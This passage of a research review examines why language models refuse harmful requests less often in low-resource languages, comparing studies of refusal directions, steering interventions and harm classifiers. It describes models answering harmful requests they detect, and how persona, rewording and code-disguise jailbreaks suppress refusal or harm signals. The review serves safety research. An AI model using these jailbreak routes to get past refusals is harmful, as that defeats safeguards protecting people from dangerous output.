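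The Bashkir estimate was probably poor because the model refused too rarely in Bashkir. If it answers nearly nine in ten harmful requests, the difference between harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect their topics. In that case, the failure is weak evidence that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for Bashkir. Wang and colleagues had found the same with Yoruba, where the direction transferred poorly except in Gemma, the safest model in that language.

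Comparing directions at a single layer can also miss some of what the languages share. Ivanova compared them at layer 30, which she had selected for English. At that layer, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. The Bashkir and English directions were more alike between layers 35 and 40, and the Tajik and English directions were more alike between layers 20 and 25.

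Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 24.7% to about 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Compliance more than halved in Bashkir and Tajik, though Ivanova describes the effect in both as limited. The English direction can therefore produce many refusals in languages where the model otherwise rarely refuses.

Weak separation explains these results better than it explained Llama's. The silhouette scores were 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. Safety fell in the same order, except that Tajik was slightly less safe than Bashkir. Yoruba's score was more than three times as high in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but that model was also very unsafe in Yoruba, so the same score can correspond to different levels of safety even within one model family.

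English looks somewhat special in Ivanova's results, because its direction worked better than the Belarusian one in all four languages. But the model also refused most reliably in English, which probably made the English estimate more accurate. Chinese would have been a better comparison because Alibaba built the model, but Ivanova didn't estimate a direction from it. The study also covers only one model. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she is least confident in the Bashkir ones.

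### Where the directions are not parallel

Studies of African languages give stronger reasons to doubt that refusal directions are parallel everywhere. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* compares English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It measures how much of the English difference each language retains:

*retained share = (r<sub>English</sub> · r<sub>L</sub>) / (r<sub>English</sub> · r<sub>English</sub>)*

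This measure depends on both direction and length. In the two-dimensional example, Swahili would retain 40%, because its difference is parallel to the English one and two-fifths as long. In the real models, the retained share at layer 16 was between −7.4% and 8.6% for translated requests in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The cosine similarities in these cases ran from −0.15 to 0.14, so the differences were nearly at right angles to the English ones, which a shorter distance between harmful and harmless requests can't explain.

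The exception was Swahili in Llama, with a cosine similarity of 0.46 and a retained share of 27%. The Swahili difference was therefore about 59% as long as the English one (0.27 / 0.46). This means that in Llama, Swahili partly shared the English direction, and the groups were also closer together than in English. In Mistral, the Swahili direction pointed slightly away from the English one.

These comparisons have the same weakness as the Bashkir ones, since the models rarely refused in the four languages. On average, they assigned a standard refusal a probability of only about 1%, so the differences may be poor evidence about refusal. The models also split some Amharic words into so many tokens that the hidden states may be unreliable.

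Ifebi and colleagues fitted five directions that separated harmful from harmless requests in English, using Llama, Qwen and Aya models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Only the first also worked well in other languages. In Qwen, the distance it put between the two groups averaged 5.3 outside English, compared with 9.7 in English. In Llama it averaged 0.75, compared with 2.8. It was close to zero in the lowest-resource languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu. The fitting procedure favored directions that worked across languages, so some transfer is unsurprising, but the other four directions were fitted the same way and didn't transfer.

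Adding the English direction can still produce refusals in some of these languages. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) reports that adding it raised Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. In Arabic, which has far more web text than these four, the rate fell by 20 points. Faruna takes this as evidence that models represent safety differently in Arabic.

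The Arabic result conflicts with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who included Arabic among their 14 languages and report that adding a direction consistently lowered compliance. Some of Faruna's Arabic figures are also inconsistent. Faruna reports that Llama-3-8B refused 90% of harmful Arabic requests before the intervention and 21 points more after it, which is impossible because it would total 111%.

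The gains in the four Nigerian languages are also hard to interpret. With the English direction added, Llama-3-8B also refused nearly every harmless request, as in the two-dimensional example when the push is too large. Many of the smaller models' apparent refusals were statements that they didn't understand the language. Mistral-7B did better in Igala, where its refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 75 points while it refused only 6% of harmless ones. Faruna didn't measure refusals of harmless requests for the 70-billion-parameter model, so its near-perfect results don't show whether it could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

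## Does the model miss the harm, or recognise it and answer anyway?

Small open models often contain a signal that a request in a low-resource language is harmful, but answer it anyway. The signal tends to be weaker than in English, and may be almost absent in some of the languages with the least text.

### What each failure would mean

If a model misses the harm in a Swahili request, it fails to refuse because it doesn't fully understand the request, which counts against mismatched generalization. The English-centric account can explain this failure, since a request that maps poorly onto English-like representations may lose the part of its meaning that makes it harmful. A shortage of Swahili text in pretraining can also explain it. Extra refusal examples in Swahili would help little until the model had learned more Swahili.

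A model that recognises the harm and answers anyway fits mismatched generalization in its strict sense. The imbalanced-data account can also explain this failure, because a model may need some examples in a language, perhaps only a few dozen, before it refuses requests it recognises as harmful in that language. The distinction is therefore a better test of mismatched generalization than of the other two accounts.

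### An early look at gradients

In 2024, Li and colleagues in the USTC group looked for the cause inside a model, Vicuna-7B. They gave it 28 harmful questions in each of nine languages. For each of the 252 inputs, they computed a gradient at the last layer, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in that layer's values. They compressed the results to two dimensions and plotted them. The points formed a tight cluster on the left and a scattered region on the right. Swahili, Arabic and Russian, which the group describes as languages with high attack success, had more points on the right, while English, Chinese and French had more on the left.

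The regions match attack success only loosely. Vicuna fulfilled Russian and Chinese requests almost equally often, yet the two languages fell on opposite sides. The test also had no harmless questions, so the regions can't show whether the model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They may just reflect how familiar the model was with each language. The researchers also didn't change the model's internal state to see whether its replies changed, so even a perfect match would only be a correlation.

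Li and colleagues also deleted words one at a time to see which ones most affected the model. With English questions, the model focused on a few telling words when it refused, while a successful jailbreak template spread its focus more widely. When they compared languages, they found the reverse, with the model focusing more narrowly when the attack succeeded. Neither pattern is a reliable sign that the model recognised the harm.

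### Scoring Khmer prompts with a direction from other languages

Aziz and colleagues, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, tested the distinction more directly, using translations of the same prompts in 23 languages: ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 78.9% in the medium-resource ones, but only 43.9% in the low-resource ones.

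The researchers computed one harmfulness direction from prompts in the ten high-resource languages, then scored prompts in the other languages along it. If a model represents harm in Khmer much as it does in those ten languages, harmful Khmer prompts should score higher than harmless ones, even though the researchers used no Khmer prompts to compute the direction.

They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows an example with invented scores for a model that refuses any request scoring above 4, and includes the silhouette score for comparison.

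| Language | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUC | Silhouette | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 3 of 3 |
| Swahili | 1, 3, 5 | −1, 0, 2 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1 of 3 |

The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of harmful and harmless Swahili prompts, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The model still answers two of the three harmful prompts, because their scores are too low to trigger a refusal. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when all the scores fall.

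In the real models, the AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and far above 0.5 even in the weakest low-resource cases. Only six of the languages are low-resource, so the AUC could be above 0.85 in most languages even if it were lower in all six. But several combinations of model and language had a high AUC and a low refusal rate, as one would expect if the model recognised the harm and answered anyway.

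Harmful prompts in low-resource languages also scored lower on average in all three models, as in the invented example. When the researchers used the scores to classify prompts, they could often find a better threshold with just one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language. A new threshold could help only because the scores still tended to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

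The direction may partly reflect differences between the two collections of prompts rather than between harmful and harmless requests. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar sets, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Aziz and colleagues also tried harmful prompts from MultiJail and from IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesian and related languages. Their best classifier for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.93 with MultiJail and 0.90 with IndoSafety. For Llama the figures were 0.77 and 0.71. The harmless prompts still came from Alpaca, so this check only partly resolves the problem.

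### Turning recognition into refusal

Adding the direction to the models' hidden states restored many refusals in low-resource languages, although Qwen needed more of it there than in high-resource languages. The part of the model that produces refusals therefore works in those languages once the signal is strong enough. The restored refusals alone don't show that the model recognised the harm.

In a second experiment, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on ten measurements of the hidden state, derived from the high-resource languages, and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They added the harmfulness direction when the classifier labelled a request harmful and removed it otherwise. The table shows average percentages across the six low-resource languages.

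| Model | Harmful refused before | Harmful requests the classifier caught | Harmful refused after | Harmless refused before | Harmless refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 84.5 | 62.7 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | 67.9 | 48.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

The classifier caught far more harmful requests than Qwen or Llama had refused, so the models contained much of the information needed to identify harm but did not use it. But the classifier, like LASA's, may draw a distinction that the model itself never makes.

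Calibration mattered most for Llama. Without examples in the target language, the same method made Qwen and Gemma refuse more selectively, but it shrank the gap between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 points to 19.0. Llama's signal in low-resource languages evidently differs too much from its signal in high-resource languages for a classifier to use it without adjustment.

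The remaining failures differ between models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that still got an answer. In Qwen, it had caught 68% of such requests, but adding the direction still didn't produce a refusal. Llama's failures split about evenly between missed and caught requests. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to fit all three models, even when the prompts and languages are the same.

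In the extreme case of Amharic, the classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests harmful, yet Qwen failed to refuse more than half of all harmful requests after both steps. Qwen may not have been able to write a refusal in Amharic. It scored 26.2% on an exam translated into the language, and guessing would give about 25%. The judge model that labelled the replies was also instructed to count garbled or irrelevant text as not refusing. Some of the replies counted as not refusing may therefore have been nonsense, rather than cases where Qwen missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway.

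The models' near-chance exam scores also weaken the claim that the intervention preserved their usefulness. Accuracy hardly changed, but it had little room to fall.

Aziz and colleagues conclude that the refusal gap reflects a failure to act more than a failure to recognise harm. That depends on what counts as recognition. If only the order of the scores matters, the models recognise most of the harm. If recognition comes in degrees, a lower score means weaker recognition, and the failure begins there. Their results rule out a complete absence of recognition in many cases, but not weaker recognition.

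### Matched prompts in Minionese

The *Minionese* study from the California Institute of Technology avoids comparing prompts from two different collections. Ifebi and colleagues replaced only the harmful phrases in each harmful prompt to create a harmless counterpart of similar length and structure. They then trained a simple classifier for each language on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

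In the 13 languages of the top three resource tiers, which include Hindi and Swahili, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. The models answered a large share of harmful requests in some of these languages even though the harm was detectable in their layers. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the late layers. In Guaraní, silhouette scores were around or below zero throughout, which suggests that the models hardly separated harmful from harmless requests.

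Ifebi and colleagues describe the refusal mechanism as "intact but untriggered". They found no language in which the harm signal was adequate but the refusal signal was suppressed. In most cases both signals were weak, and in a few of the lowest-resource cases the harm signal was the main problem. "Recognise it and answer anyway" is therefore too simple a description. The classification also depends on a refusal threshold of 0.95, and the researchers don't explain how they chose it.

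Languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a stronger refusal signal in Qwen (correlation 0.53), but a weaker one in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). The Llama and Aya results fit poorly with the idea that refusal fails only because the harm signal is too weak, since the two signals should then rise together across languages. In those two models, the link between recognition and refusal may itself differ between languages.

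The study also compares the directions that the classifiers rely on in different languages. These were 40° to 65° from the English directions even in the highest tier, where refusal mostly works, and 85° to 90° in the lowest. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart. But some of the difference may be noise, because a classifier trained on a few hundred prompts can't estimate a direction precisely in such a space.

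### Signals in African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports the bleakest result, that harmful prompts retained less than 10% of the English refusal signal in nearly every case. The researchers infer that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't route them to a safety mechanism.

The researchers' main evidence that the model encodes the concepts is the similarity between two versions of each harmful prompt, one translated literally and one adapted to local culture. The differences between harmful and safe prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 across the two versions. However, both versions were in the same language, and the researchers subtracted the same safe-prompt average from both, so the similarity would be high even if the model had understood only the prompts' topics.

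The safe prompts create a larger problem because their source varied by language. The English ones came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a set of translated sentences, and the rest from two general instruction datasets. The difference between harmful and safe prompts in Twi therefore includes a difference between two kinds of text, and there is no reason to expect that to match the corresponding difference in English. This alone could push the retained signal towards zero.

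The paper also describes one example inconsistently. The main text presents a Swahili reply from Mistral as evidence that the model clearly understood a harmful request, but a note beside the example describes Mistral as having a limited understanding of that request and no understanding of its literal version.

Faruna's study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests the other half of the question, whether refusal works once something triggers it. The method takes the English refusal direction *v* and changes each hidden state *h* to

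*h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v) v*

This raises any score below *α* to exactly *α* and leaves higher scores unchanged. It applies to both harmful and harmless requests, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising harm. Recognition can show only in how much more often the model then refuses harmful requests than harmless ones. The table gives refusal rates, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting.

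| Language | Harmful refused before | Harmful refused after | Harmless refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 |
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 |

In Igala and Igbo, the model refused far more of the harmful requests than of the harmless ones, so it seems to have used information about harm that it had previously ignored. In Hausa it refused both kinds about equally, which suggests it more likely missed the harm. The contrast is tentative because many refusals by the smaller models were statements that they didn't understand the language. Faruna also applied the change at layer 26 of Qwen's 28, so close to the output that it may have worked mainly by making the words of a refusal more likely.

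Faruna also measured how far each language's harmful requests lie from the English ones in Llama-3-8B, as one minus the cosine similarity of their average representations. Arabic and Yoruba were almost equally far from English, at 0.90 and 0.95, yet Llama refused 90% of the Arabic requests and 14% of the Yoruba ones. Igbo was much closer, at 0.41, but Llama refused only 30% of its requests. Under the English-centric account, Llama should refuse more often in languages closer to English, and these figures don't show that pattern. They aren't a strict test, because without harmless requests the measure can't separate harm from other differences between languages.

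The English direction failed in Arabic, and Faruna rules out a high starting refusal rate as the cause because Qwen refused only 11% of Arabic requests to begin with. Aziz and colleagues found that the same Qwen model refused 82.5% of their Arabic requests. The two studies used different prompts, and Faruna also set an unusually strong penalty on repeated words, which can distort a model's replies. The failure may therefore be due more to Faruna's test setup than to Arabic itself.

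### Why the measurements disagree

Wang and colleagues at LMU Munich attributed weak refusal outside English to poor separation of harmful from harmless requests. Their finding can be consistent with the high AUCs because the two results use different measures. In the invented example, moving from English to Swahili lowers the AUC from 1.00 to 0.89 and the silhouette score from 0.73 to 0.12. The silhouette score falls when the groups spread out or move closer together, even if a single threshold could still separate most harmful prompts from harmless ones. When researchers compute the score from whole hidden states, variation unrelated to harm also affects it.

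Swahili shows the same contrast in real models. In *Minionese*, its silhouette scores were far below those of other languages in its tier, but its AUC stayed high. Qwen2.5-14B may therefore still rank harmful Yoruba requests above harmless ones, despite the low silhouette score Ivanova found for Yoruba. Even when harm is readable in the hidden states, weak separation would cause a model with a fixed refusal threshold to fail on many requests.

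The choice of layer explains some of the other differences. Aziz and colleagues measured harm at layer 15 of 28 in Qwen and layer 10 of 32 in Llama, whereas the near-chance results for Yoruba in *Minionese* come from late layers. A model could represent the harm partway through and lose it later. *When Safety Speaks a Language* finds its strongest safety signals in late layers, but it looks for features that predict whether the model's *reply* will be harmful, which are closer to how the model acts than to whether it recognises harm. In Llama and Qwen, these features were also most entangled with features that identify the language, while in Gemma the two stayed largely separate. That could be one reason Gemma acts on harm more reliably across languages, though the study included no low-resource language.

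Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored clearly above harmless ones along a direction shared across languages, while *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found almost no shared direction. Both tested Swahili and Amharic on Qwen2.5-7B, at layers 15 and 16, so the choice of layer can't explain the conflict. The data are the more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts in every language. This makes their comparison fairer, but their direction could partly track subject matter, since the topics carry over in translation.

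### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Aziz and colleagues compute their harmfulness direction the same way others compute a refusal direction, so a low score could mean either that the model detects less harm or that it is less likely to refuse.

Measuring at different positions in the input may help to separate recognising harm from refusing. Following earlier work, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and refusal at the template tokens that follow it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. Aziz and colleagues took their Llama measurements at layer 10, where the two signals are probably hard to tell apart.

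Chua and colleagues compared types of jailbreak and found both kinds of failure. Asking Llama to adopt a persona suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Rewording a request to look innocent suppressed the harmfulness signal instead, and disguising it as code suppressed both the signal and refusal. With personas and rewording, the harmfulness signal was strong again while the model was writing its harmful reply, too late to stop it.

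Their paper, from Tsinghua University, Southeast University in Nanjing and Microsoft, comes closest to testing the distinction among the mainland Chinese work covered here, but it compares jailbreaks rather than languages. LASA tested whether harm is readable across languages but didn't measure a separate refusal signal. The shared safety neurons that Zhang and colleagues at Nanjing identified can't show which explanation is right either, because neurons that detect harm and neurons that start a refusal would both pass their selection test.

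*Minionese* measured the two signals at separate positions across languages, but it didn't change either one to see how the replies were affected. A decisive experiment would strengthen only the harmfulness signal in Swahili requests, at a layer where the two signals have different directions. A refusal would mean that weak recognition had been the problem, while an answer would mean that the link from recognition to refusal was missing. Running the same experiment on harmless requests would show whether the model had become better at recognising harm or just more likely to refuse.
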